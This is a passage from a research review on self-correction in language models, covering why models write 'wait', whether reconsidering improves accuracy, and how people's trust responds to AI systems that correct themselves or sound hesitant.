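A model without a blind spot isn't necessarily good at finding errors. On the hardest problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's traces was right only 49% of the time with either placement.

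### Why ordinary models miss their own errors

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In the example conversations usually used to train chatbots, the typical reply contains none of the words that often begin a correction, such as "wait", "but", "no" or "hmm". The typical example contains 30 of these words in one collection of reasoning traces and 170 in another. A model trained on the chatbot conversations therefore has few examples of people changing their minds partway through an answer.

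To test this explanation, Tsui briefly trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces, and the model's blind spot shrank by 76%. It shrank on maths problems even though more than 98% of the traces had nothing to do with maths, so the model had learned a general habit of going back over its text.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Kang and colleagues that training on more corrective traces made no difference. But they trained only on traces full of checks, and varied only how many of those checks fixed an error. Tsui started with a model that rarely reviewed its text. A model may need some examples to learn the habit of checking, and then gain little from seeing more checks that fix an error.

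Tsui also compared the activations of two small models, from the Llama and Qwen families, when an error appeared in a user's message and when it appeared in the model's own reply. Shifting the activations towards the "user's message" state made the models correct more of the errors in their own text, while a random shift of the same size generally did not. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations in that direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism. Tsui suggests that models have learned from ordinary text that writers tend to reconsider after such words.

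### Telling a model to reconsider

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested a similar prompt on a mixture of right and wrong answers, so it could do harm as well as good. They had found that spontaneous changes of course went with wrong answers, and wanted to know whether a prompted one would help. After each first attempt they queried the model again with the same settings and an added cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step."

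Across 320,000 pairs of maths answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy rose from 32.2% on the first pass to 40.6% on the second. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. The changes were indiscriminate, affecting about 23% of both the wrong and the right answers. Accuracy rose because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At those rates, a model that started with more than about half its answers right would have lost accuracy.

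The rates were different in the two larger models, and one of them did lose accuracy:

| Model (maths only) | Right at first | Right after the cue | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

According to the paper's abstract, the cue reliably improves accuracy when the model is uncertain. The Llama result, in an appendix, makes that hard to accept as a general claim. The Qwen2.5-7B figures come from a much smaller sample of about 14,000 pairs.

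Uncertainty seemed to matter for the smallest model. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next words, and identified the most uncertain fifth of the maths attempts. On the second pass, accuracy rose by 15.4 points in that group and by 5.8 points in the rest. But only 20% of the uncertain answers were right at first, so fewer could change from right to wrong. Once they adjusted for the problem and for whether the first answer was right, uncertainty hardly predicted success on the second pass. The link was much stronger in a smaller experiment with the final version of the model and three other cues, so the question remains open.

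### What would a plain second attempt give?

A second attempt changes some answers by luck, even if the model never looks for an error. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time and tries it twice, starting afresh each time. It has a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) of going from wrong to right, and the same chance of going from right to wrong. On average, fresh attempts therefore fix as many answers as they spoil, however hard the problem is.

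By that standard, the cue helped the smallest model somewhat in maths, where the model repaired more than twice as many answers as it spoiled. The cue helped very little in the crosswords, where the model repaired 5,380 answers and spoiled 5,004. With Llama, using the cue was worse than starting again.

Reconsideration may not explain all of the maths gain. The cue also told the model to think step by step, an instruction that has long improved the answers of ordinary models. The second pass may also have let the model finish work that the 750-token limit had cut short. The experiment compared only a first attempt and a cued one. A second pass with a neutral prompt such as "Continue" would have helped to separate these explanations.

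Simply trying a second time looks much better when a correct answer on either attempt counts as a success. If each attempt has a 30% chance of being right, at least one of two independent attempts will be right 51% of the time. A programmer can benefit from this when tests show which version runs, but a user without an answer key doesn't know which of the two answers to keep.

### Reflection on a task without an answer key

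Weatherhead and colleagues counted successes in that more generous way, on a task with many possible answers and strict rules. They asked eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each new question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy the published test.

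Each model worked through eight sessions of four questions. It had to invent the questions in half of the sessions and could adapt existing trick questions in the other half. Three of the eight tested models also judged the results, and any one judge could fail a question. Their verdicts agreed only moderately with human graders' verdicts.

The models then had to explain each failure and write advice for themselves. They retried with that advice as keywords, an explanation or step-by-step instructions, and also retried without it. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, averaged over the four kinds of retry.

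Much of this gain could come from having another go. If each failed question simply had the same 23% chance again, the share would rise to about 41%. The comparison differs between the two versions of the task:

| Task | Valid at first | Expected from a plain second chance | Valid after retrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent questions | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| Adapt existing ones | 29% | 49% | 60% |

The expected figures are rough because they assume that every question is equally hard. They still suggest that reflecting, combined with being told they had failed a question, helped the models when they could draw on existing material but not when they had to invent something. The models' own advice made little difference. A plain retry did about as well as a retry with keywords or instructions. Retries with an explanation did somewhat better, although within six of the eight models the difference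 could have been due to chance.

When a retry failed, it failed in the same way as before 85% of the time, even after the model had written an account of what had gone wrong. Chance alone would have produced a match 75% of the time, because a few kinds of failure were so common.

In one example from the paper, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads that double in area and wrote in its reasoning that the riddle wasn't part of the test, though it is one of the original questions. On the second attempt, the model gave the same justification and the same riddle. Anyone reading that reasoning would have seen the model state the right rule and appear to check its choice against it.

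Models marketed for their reasoning had no advantage here. The paper's statistical test puts them slightly behind the others, but the averages for individual models show a gain of about 22 points in both groups. These models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may have learned more of the published test, but it would still be difficult to check a question against everything in print.

### Where the word "wait" comes from

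The best-known example of self-correction in AI is the "aha moment" in R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained a base model, which had only learned to predict text, by rewarding right answers and correct formatting. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* recounts that the model's responses grew longer and more accurate, and that it began to reconsider what it had written, often with phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively". Many readers concluded that reinforcement learning had taught the model to doubt itself.

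Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, on 500 maths problems. It already wrote "Aha!" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. One response included "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking", which read like a transcript or a forum post. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but the researchers found that more reflection did not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

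They also found that GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1-Zero, has a flaw that could make responses needlessly long. GRPO divides the reward or penalty for each attempt by its length, so a wrong attempt of 2,000 tokens receives only a quarter as much penalty per token as one of 500 tokens. The same rule favours short attempts when the answer is right. Training can therefore push a model towards long wrong answers, which leave more room for hesitation. This may have added to the association between "wait" and errors in some models. A corrected version of the algorithm stopped wrong answers from growing in this way.

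Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of many open models. They examined 18 reinforcement-learning runs that began with base models that hardly ever used it. Accuracy on a standard set of maths problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs the word still appeared less than once every 20,000 tokens. One of these models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, improved from 10.8% to 91.4%, though its starting score was low partly because of the prompt format. It wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. Other hesitation phrases, such as "hold on" and "let me check", did not replace "wait".

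Training models to imitate reasoning traces had a very different effect. Developers had fine-tuned 14 models on such traces, again starting from base models that didn't use the word, and 13 of them began to write it, typically about once every 280 tokens. The other model began opening sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead.

Olmo 3's developers released its intermediate versions, which show when the model began to write "wait" more often. The word was almost absent after the main phase of pretraining and became about a hundred times as common during mid-training, a later phase whose data included reasoning traces. The comparison can't show which examples caused the increase.

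Reinforcement learning can make a model that already writes "wait" use the word more often. One run on Olmo 3 raised the rate from about 5 to more than 12 per 1,000 tokens. The rate nearly quadrupled on primary-school maths but rose by only about half on much harder contest problems, so the extra "waits" weren't a response to difficulty. One solution contained the word 36 times, including in the sentence "Wait, 2 is 2/1." But a different training recipe on the same base model did not increase the rate, and in another experiment reinforcement learning removed the word from a model that had learned it by imitation.

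Some of the extra hesitation was meaningful. Kou and colleagues gave Olmo 3 partial solutions, with and without a planted arithmetic error, and recorded whether a word such as "wait" or "hmm" followed within two sentences. After reinforcement learning, these words distinguished errors from correct steps better than before. The model also wrote them more often overall, so any single one is less remarkable.

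How often a model writes "wait", like how much it backtracks, is a poor guide to its accuracy. Qwen3.8-27B writes the word about once every 1,100 tokens and solves 96% of the standard maths problems, while the older QwQ-32B writes it nearly five times as often.

### The word and the skill

Counting "waits" can miss self-correction that uses other words. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce R1's training in which the model developed complex self-correction without the "wait, aha" tone. Some researchers therefore look for the behaviour itself, as in *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which used GPT-4o to look for backtracking and checks of intermediate results. But Kou and colleagues found that an AI judge tracking revisions over training can report the opposite trend from human reviewers.

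Models can learn to write "wait" without learning to find errors because of how they are trained. Imitation rewards a model for producing the next word of an example, and "wait" is much easier to predict than the discovery that should follow it. Reinforcement learning on final answers then reinforces useless "waits" along with useful ones, so neither method directly rewards finding an error.

### Evidence that the habits help

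Even if the wording is inherited, the habits that go with it may help a model learn. Gandhi and colleagues (2025) studied four of them: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) took up the same four and argued more broadly that good reasoning traces resemble a conversation, in which one voice proposes something and another objects.

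In their training experiments, rewarding a small base model only for accuracy and format made it question itself and shift perspective more often. They also trained two 3-billion-parameter models on example traces before reinforcement learning. The models that had seen dialogue-like traces then improved faster than those that had seen monologues, especially early on. Both results suggest that self-questioning contributes to the models' reasoning.

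This doesn't contradict the finding that reinforcement learning rarely introduces the word "wait". Kim and colleagues looked for self-questioning in any wording, and a base model may already do a little of it, which training can build on. Also, their main test task was Countdown, where checking an answer is easy and nearly always shows whether it is right.

The same researchers then experimented on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output. They found an internal feature that responds to expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model played Countdown. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the model verified its work and backtracked more often. Strengthening a random feature helped much less.

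The feature seems to have done more than prompt checks. In the researchers' statistical breakdown, the four habits accounted for just over a fifth of the improvement. Suppressing the feature lowered accuracy only from 27.1% to 23.8%, so the model had not been relying on it much before the experiment.

Training can also teach a model to check its work when it is actually uncertain, without showing it any examples of checking. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) had two small models answer each maths question ten times and used the share of right answers as a confidence score. They then trained the models only to state that score after an answer. The training gave no feedback on the reasoning, but one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, went from checking its work in less than 1.5% of its responses to 20%, mostly when its confidence was low.

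Llama's accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3% on problems like those used in training, and from 41.2% to 56.6% on a harder set. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained less than two points on each. When Jang and colleagues gave Llama random confidence scores instead, it lost most of its gain on the first set and most of the extra length in its responses. So the improvement depended on the model learning which questions it tended to get wrong.

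## How do people judge an AI that corrects itself?

People rate an AI that corrects a real mistake well above one that leaves it standing, but below one that never made it. Trivial slips are an exception, since a chatbot that corrects a typo can seem more human and more helpful than one that makes no mistakes. But people tend to accept an AI's advice less after it reverses itself or uses a hesitant phrase. Most of these experiments used voice assistants, scripted chatbots or games rather than reasoning traces, so they apply only by analogy to a model that writes "wait, that's wrong" in its reasoning.

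### Two predictions

A correction reveals that the system made a mistake and that it noticed. Research on trust between people gives some reason to expect the noticing to matter more. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) draws on attribution theory, which holds that people forgive a mistake more readily if they attribute it to missing information rather than incompetence. Correcting a mistake makes it easier to believe that missing information was the cause. The paper also cites work on trust repair, according to which the best way to regain trust after a failure of competence is to show that one can find and fix the problem.

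With machines, however, the mistake itself may do lasting damage to trust. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which a statistical model and human forecasters predicted how well business students had done or how many air passengers had left each US state. In four of the studies, participants first saw the model's results, a human's, both or neither. They then chose whether the model or the human would determine their bonus.

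The model forecast better than the humans, whose errors were 15% to 29% larger for the students and 90% to 97% larger for the passengers. Yet people who had seen the model make forecasts, including wrong ones, were less likely to bet on it. In the first study, average confidence in the model was about 3.1 out of 5 among people who hadn't seen its forecasts and 2.6 among those who had. Watching humans make bigger mistakes did not consistently lower confidence in humans. Participants had money at stake, but the model never corrected a forecast. The studies therefore measure how people respond to visible errors, but not how much confidence a correction could restore.

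People now tend to rely heavily on chatbots until they see evidence of inaccuracy. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, discuss five of them with an adviser, and then answer those five again. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to follow a consistently right chatbot 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%. In an experiment comparing chatbot and human advisers, participants followed the chatbots 83% of the time and the humans 65%.

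These results are more consistent than they seem. In the older studies too, people who hadn't yet seen the model's forecasts had more confidence in it than in the human. Jones and colleagues add that people often fail to notice a chatbot's errors unless somebody points them out. A visible correction could point them out, since the model's own text then reveals that it was wrong.

So the effect of a correction should depend on what the user already knows. Someone who asked for relaxing music and hears heavy metal already knows about the error, so a correction can only improve their view of the AI. Someone reading the coat trace may accept that 20% of 150 is 35 until the model writes "Wait, that's wrong", so the correction also reveals the mistake. To separate these effects, a study needs one group that sees the mistake go uncorrected and another that sees no mistake.

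### Mistakes that cost the user something

*My Bad! Repairing Intelligent Voice Assistant Errors Improves Interaction* (Cuadra, Li and colleagues, 2021) included both groups. The researchers asked 101 students to use Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, for four tasks, such as sending a message and playing music, and to imagine that it could see their faces. They scripted Alexa to misunderstand some students' requests and, for some of those students, to then attempt a repair with lines such as "You don't seem pleased. Did I get that wrong?" One of the four groups got the attempted repairs although Alexa had made no mistake.

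Afterwards, the students rated how successful, efficient and frustrated they had felt, and how calm or anxious Alexa had seemed. The table compares three groups with the students whose Alexa made no mistakes and attempted no repairs. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary between people. By the usual rule of thumb, a difference of 0.8 or more is large.

| What Alexa did | Students felt less successful by | Alexa seemed less calm by |
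|---|---|---|
| Made mistakes and left them | 3.75 | no clear difference |
| Made mistakes and repaired them | 1.44 | no clear difference |
| Made no mistakes but attempted repairs | 0.89 | 1.56 |

Students rated the error-free Alexa highest, although the researchers had predicted that they would prefer a repaired mistake to no mistake at all. Mistakes lowered the ratings, and repairing them reversed more than half of that drop. Needless repair also lowered the ratings, and it was the only behaviour that made Alexa seem anxious.

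Repairing a real mistake raised ratings by 2.3 standard deviations, while a needless repair lowered them by 0.9. If those figures held elsewhere, attempting a repair would raise the average rating whenever the chance of a mistake was above about 28%, because 0.28 × 2.3 roughly equals 0.72 × 0.9. By this rough rule, a model that is right 95% of the time would probably lower its ratings by voicing doubt about every answer, though the rule concerns pleasing users rather than helping them.

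Eight of the 30 students who experienced needless repair later reported that Alexa had made mistakes and repaired them. Needless repair can therefore persuade people that there was an error and that the system deserves credit for fixing it.

The parallel with reasoning models is loose. Students had to answer Alexa's question even when it was a false alarm, whereas a needless check inside a closed drop-down only makes the user wait a little longer. Alexa also claimed to be reacting to the student's expression, so even its genuine repairs weren't intrinsic self-correction. And the study measured only ratings, so it doesn't show whether students would have trusted Alexa with anything that mattered.

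### Typos

Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch (2024), in *Imperfectly Human*, found what Cuadra and colleagues had looked for in vain, a corrected error that people preferred to none. Their experiments and pilot work involved 3,399 people in all. In a typical experiment, a customer-service agent called Angela wrote "esle" and then sent a message correcting it to "else", or spelled the word properly the first time. Participants rated how human and how helpful the agent seemed, mostly on seven-point scales:

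| Experiment | Seemed human: corrected typo | Seemed human: no typo | Seemed helpful: corrected typo | Seemed helpful: no typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live chat with a scripted bot | 3.99 | 3.27 | 4.91 | 4.70 |
| Screenshot of a greeting | 5.15 | 2.73 | 5.12 | 4.02 |
| Chat that participants watched | 4.49 | 3.15 | 4.59 | 4.10 |

All the differences are statistically clear except the one for helpfulness in the live chat. This exception matters because the live chat was the only experiment in the table where people interacted with the agent themselves. Bluvstein and colleagues suggest that helpfulness was hard to judge because the bot asked personal questions and didn't solve any problems.

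The correction, rather than the typo, made the agent seem more human. In another live chat, the agent scored 4.07 for humanness when it corrected its typos, 3.50 when it left them and 3.45 when it made none. People don't seem to expect this. In the pilot study, participants predicted that customers would be much less interested in dealing with an agent that made and corrected typos.

The results of the Alexa and typo experiments may differ because Alexa's mistakes got in the way of what the student was trying to do, whereas a typo delays the reader by only a second. Bluvstein and colleagues note that typos are relatively harmless and that people didn't treat them as evidence about the agent's general competence. They leave open how people would respond to incorrect information.

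The experiments also measured different things. Seeming human is different from making the user feel successful. A typo suggests a human typist, and in most of the typo experiments participants didn't know whether they were dealing with a person. When they knew that the agent was a chatbot, correcting a typo raised its humanness score by only 0.72 points, from 2.53 to 3.25, compared with 1.83 points when they didn't know. The gain in helpfulness, however, did not clearly depend on whether they knew.

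A correction in a reasoning trace has something in common with both. Like a typo, the discount of 35 in the coat problem doesn't harm the reader, since the final answer is right. But it is an arithmetic error, and the user is relying on the model for arithmetic. A reader could reasonably take it as evidence about the model's competence, though few people would read a typo like "esle" that way.

### Edits that fix nothing

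If people like seeing an AI correct itself, a program could imitate this without correcting anything. In *Beyond Words*, Zhou and Hu (2024) built a chatbot on GPT-3.5 that appeared to type its replies with human pauses, and that deleted, inserted or replaced text as it went. The program chose these edits at random, such as swapping a word for a synonym, so their diagnosticity was 1 by design.

Participants chatted about their hobbies with three versions of a chatbot, without knowing whether each partner was a person or a machine. One version replied normally, one paused, and one both paused and edited. On a five-point scale, the version that did both scored 3.82 for competence, against 3.45 for the normal one, and 2.91 for being humanlike, against 2.46. Six of the 11 participants liked it best. Some called it "smarter", but one participant found its imitation of human behaviour creepy.

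With 11 participants, none of those differences was statistically significant. The researchers also describe an improvement in perceived trustworthiness, but the questionnaire they list had no item on trust. The study's design is more useful than its results. Any trust that random edits produced would be unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, so a larger version that asked participants about trust and let them act on the AI's answers would directly test whether displaying self-correction can attract trust without earning it.

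The version that only paused did worst, scoring 2.27 for naturalness against 2.91 for the normal version. Participants found it slow and robotic. Perhaps people see hesitation as thought only when it leads to something visible, such as a changed word, but the sample is too small to say, and the study didn't include a version that edited without pausing.

### Who makes the correction

Sen and Lee studied a more serious kind of error, false health information. They recruited 120 people to chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and their favourite food. Drew then made a false statement, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a webpage. They then rated Drew on seven-point scales:

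| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Webpage | 4.76 | 4.78 |

Drew's advantage seems to have come from admitting the mistake. It didn't come from a more convincing correction, since all three corrections reduced belief in the false statement by about the same amount. One participant said that anyone willing to correct their mistakes would earn more respect. In the other groups, some people reinterpreted Drew's earlier friendliness as a cover for misleading them.

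The study's design can't support the researchers' conclusion that only self-correction fixed the error "without damaging the chatbot's credibility". It had no group in which Drew made no mistake, no group in which the mistake went uncorrected, and no rating of Drew's credibility before the mistake. The results are consistent with an error-free Drew scoring 6.2 for trustworthiness, in which case self-correction left a loss of about 0.6 points and correction by others a loss of 1.4. They are also consistent with an error-free Drew scoring 5.2, in which case self-correction raised trust above where it started. The researchers mention that some people in the self-correction group did not fully regain their trust, and the Alexa ratings also suggest some remaining loss.

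Another weakness of the comparison is that people may simply think well of whichever chatbot has just explained something to them, with evidence, and invited them to discuss it. Dr. Kerry scored 5.29 for trustworthiness and 5.59 for expertise, close to the scores of the self-correcting Drew. Adding a group in which Dr. Kerry corrected the error and Drew explained some other topic just as carefully would show how much of Drew's rating came from explaining and how much from admitting a mistake. The reported statistics also imply that the main analysis covered only about 102 of the 120 people, and the paper gives no reason for the difference.

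Explaining an error seems to matter in its own right. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that 162 people generally preferred chatbot apologies that explained the error to routine or empathic ones, though this varied with the context and the person. A reasoning trace sometimes explains an error, as when the model states that 20% of 150 is 30, but a bare "wait" explains nothing. Revising work without apologising may do little for trust. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found that trust rose only slightly when a language model refined its plans, by an amount too small to distinguish from chance. Trust in a conventional planning program rose clearly over the same study, from 5.68 to 6.27 out of 7, which the researchers explain by suggesting that correct plans matter most.

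Several of Drew's users went further and inferred that the chatbot was learning. One said that "he learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". Reich and colleagues reported in 2022 that people avoid algorithms partly because they assume algorithms can't learn from mistakes, and that evidence of learning makes people more willing to use them. But Drew's correction was scripted, and a "wait" in a reasoning trace isn't evidence of learning either, because writing it doesn't change the model's parameters. The model may make the same mistake in its next conversation.

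### Hesitant wording

An AI that corrects itself often sounds unsure, and several studies have varied how sure an AI sounds. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people answers to simple factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast, along with some reasoning. They ended the reasoning with a sentence expressing confidence, a sentence expressing hesitation, or no added sentence. Every participant saw all three versions with both sound and flawed reasoning, so the added sentence did not indicate whether the reasoning was sound.

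It nevertheless changed what people accepted:

| Added sentence | Accepted the answer | Trust in the information (out of 5) | Confidence in own decision (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 96% | 4.14 | 5.96 |
| None | 91% | 3.97 | 5.59 |
| Hesitant | 84% | 3.75 | 5.31 |

Acceptance differed by 12 points between the confident and hesitant versions and by 8 points between sound and flawed reasoning (94% versus 86%). On these averages, one sentence about the model's feelings mattered at least as much as an error in the argument. Acceptance here was a choice on a questionnaire with nothing at stake, which makes it stronger evidence than a rating of trust but weaker than a bet.

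Some of the same participants named self-correction among the features they found helpful. One mentioned the times "when AI corrects itself and corrects its answer". This is compatible with the numbers, since people can value a warning because it tells them when to hold back. How a correction appears on the page also matters. The researchers' sample of flawed reasoning places Miami in California and then on the Atlantic, with no sign that the first statement was wrong. Readers may see such a change as a contradiction, and participants complained about reasoning that seemed inconsistent. The study didn't test whether adding "wait, that's wrong" between the two statements would have helped.

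*REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured reliance by what participants did in a trivia game. They saw a question and the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", but never the answer. They could rely on the AI, gaining a point if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or look the answer up later for no points. Their pay didn't depend on the score. The phrases came from models released in 2023 or earlier, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

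Participants relied significantly less on a moderately confident phrase, such as "I believe it's", when it came from an AI that usually sounded certain than when it came from one that usually sounded unsure. They seem to have judged each phrase against how confident the AI usually sounded. If self-correction works the same way, a single "wait" from an assistant that rarely doubts itself could make people wary, while the thirtieth "wait" in a long trace would have little effect. That would be sensible if the rare "wait" were also more informative, but users can't easily check whether it is.

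Even opening with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!", which has no bearing on whether the AI knows the answer, raised reliance by nearly three percentage points.

### Changing advice

An adviser who learns more over time has to choose between sticking to earlier advice and revising it. In *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*, Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) argue that either choice can give people a reason for distrust, because an adviser who never changes course may have an agenda and one who does may not know much. They built a mathematical model of the problem and then had 262 students play it as a game.

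A pot is either blue, with three blue balls and two red ones, or red, with the proportions reversed. In each round, an adviser draws three balls, putting each one back, and says "blue" or "red" to a guesser, who then guesses the pot's colour. The pot stays the same in every round. An unbiased adviser earns money when the guess is right. A biased adviser earns money whenever the guesser picks one particular colour. The guesser doesn't know which kind of adviser they have.

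Each ball shifts the odds between the two colours by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If an honest adviser has seen k more red balls than blue ones, then

odds that the pot is red = 1.5^k

A lead of ten balls makes red about 98% likely. But just after an honest adviser switches from "blue" to "red", red leads by at most three balls, because the count favoured blue or was level one round earlier. Red is then at most 77% likely. A reversal therefore shows that the adviser is probably honest, because a biased one would never switch, but also that the evidence for the new answer is weak.

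Whether the guesser should reject the new advice depends on what else they know. In some versions of the game, the guesser also draws one ball per round. A guesser who has drawn four blue balls in four rounds has enough evidence to outweigh a red lead of three and should stay with blue. Long repetition can also justify rejecting the advice, because an adviser who has said "blue" ten times in a row is more likely to be one who always says it. A guesser with no evidence of their own should follow every hint, because even a doubtful hint is slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

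The students didn't play that way. When the human adviser might be biased and they had no evidence of their own, they followed only about 75% of hints. This table shows how a reversal, and each further repetition of the same hint, multiplied the odds that a student would follow the advice, when the student drew no balls:

| Adviser | After a reversal | For each repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Human, possibly biased | × 0.43 | × 0.78 |
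| Human, known to be unbiased | × 0.39 | × 1.20 (not significant) |
| Bot, possibly biased | × 0.47 | × 0.94 (not significant) |
| Bot, known to be unbiased | × 0.58 (not significant) | × 1.29 (not significant) |

For someone who would otherwise follow 85% of hints, multiplying the odds by 0.47 lowers that to about 73%. Kamijo and colleagues conclude that the dilemma is milder with bots, which seems right for repetition. For reversals, it holds at most for a bot that people know to be unbiased, and even then the estimate suggests less compliance and is based on only 18 people. When a bot might have been biased, reversals reduced compliance nearly as much as they did with a human.

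The bots followed a simple rule, which the students had read in advance. Few users know as much about a commercial chatbot, and some may suspect that it favours its developer's interests, so they are more like the students whose bot might have been biased. Each hint in the game was also a separate piece of advice that the student had to act on. But a user who sees only the final answer, or reads the reasoning trace after it has finished, never has to act on the version that the model abandoned.

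At the end of the game, the researchers paid the students to report accurately how likely they thought it was that their adviser was unbiased. The more often the adviser had reversed, the more likely they thought it was, even though reversals made them less willing to follow the latest hint. A study that asked only about honesty would therefore have found that changing one's advice builds trust, although the students' guesses showed the opposite. Most of the favourable results on self-correcting AI come from studies that asked only about honesty.

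Greater caution after a reversal doesn't always help. Students with no evidence of their own had good reason to trust a reversed hint less, but rejecting it still reduced their chances of guessing right. Similarly, even if a chatbot's change of course is a warning sign, its answer may still be a better guess than the user's own when the user can't check it.

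## Does reading the reasoning help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Reading the reasoning may help slightly, but the evidence is weak. In the most direct test, people who read a reasoning trace accepted more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about as many of the wrong ones. The groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance. In a larger experiment, summaries of the reasoning raised trust without improving scores. These experiments varied the whole trace, so they don't isolate the effect of a "wait" or a double-check.

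### Exam problems that users couldn't check

People often ask an AI because they can't work out the answer themselves, so they can't easily check it either. Palod and colleagues recreated that situation with maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They recruited high-school graduates who could follow a solution but mostly couldn't produce one. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek's R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

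The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. The other four each saw the answer with either R1's full trace, a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. Other models wrote the summaries and arguments afterwards, so only the trace group read text that R1 had generated before answering.

The main measure was "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

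false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

Because half the answers were wrong, a participant who accepted everything would score 50%, and so on average would one who tossed a coin.

The measure can hide what people did with each kind of answer, but the acceptance rates follow from it. Trace readers accepted 64.5% of all the answers, and 41.9% of those were wrong. Wrong answers that they accepted therefore made up 27% of everything they saw. Since wrong answers made up half of what they saw, they accepted 54% of them. This table gives the rates for all five groups:

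| What participants saw | All answers accepted | False trust | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 57.3% | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 66.0% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

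The paper also contains a second, slightly different set of figures, which would fit if most groups had one fewer participant. In that set, people who read the reasoning accepted 76.0% of right answers and about 55% of wrong ones, while people who saw only the answer accepted 60.9% of right answers and about 53% of wrong ones.

### Persuasive or informative?

People who saw a trace accepted right answers about 15 points more often, and wrong ones at most two points more often. Neither set of figures supports the paper's abstract, which describes traces as "persuasive but not informative" and as raising acceptance of answers "regardless of their correctness". False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, which the researchers attribute to those people's limited knowledge of the subject. The abstract's description fits the one-sided argument a little better, since people who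 read that accepted more right answers and more wrong ones.

The figures don't show that traces are informative either. The paper reports no significance tests, and each group made only about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, was 21 points with a trace and 6 points without. If every judgement were independent, the margin of error on that 15-point improvement would be about plus or minus 19 points. The true margin is probably wider because each participant made eight judgements, so the trace may have helped people considerably or not at all.

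In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read arguments for and against an answer judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as people who read the trace. Both groups accepted right answers 21 points more often than wrong ones. Readers of the two-sided arguments accepted the fewest wrong answers, but the arguments seem to have made them more cautious than trace readers, not better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Palod and colleagues describe the arguments as the only condition that "genuinely improves" this ability, but readers of the summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone.

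The paper's example shows a possible reason. R1 had solved an integral correctly, so the model arguing against its answer had no real mistake to point to. It listed mistakes that somebody could have made, such as forgetting a factor of a half. A reader who can't do the calculus can't tell whether R1 made that mistake, so the argument gives them a reason to be cautious in general, but not to reject this answer.

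Whether more caution is useful depends on how often the model is wrong. Palod and colleagues deliberately made half the answers wrong, because accepting everything works well with a nearly perfect model. If a model were right 95% of the time and the acceptance rates stayed the same, false trust would be between 3.5% and 4.5% in all five groups, and most bad decisions would be rejections of right answers. Trace readers would reject 25% of the right answers, readers of the two-sided arguments 32%, and people who saw only the answer 40%. People who knew how reliable the model was would presumably reject fewer. Still, for the stronger models of late 2026, the main benefit of a trace might be persuading people to accept right answers.
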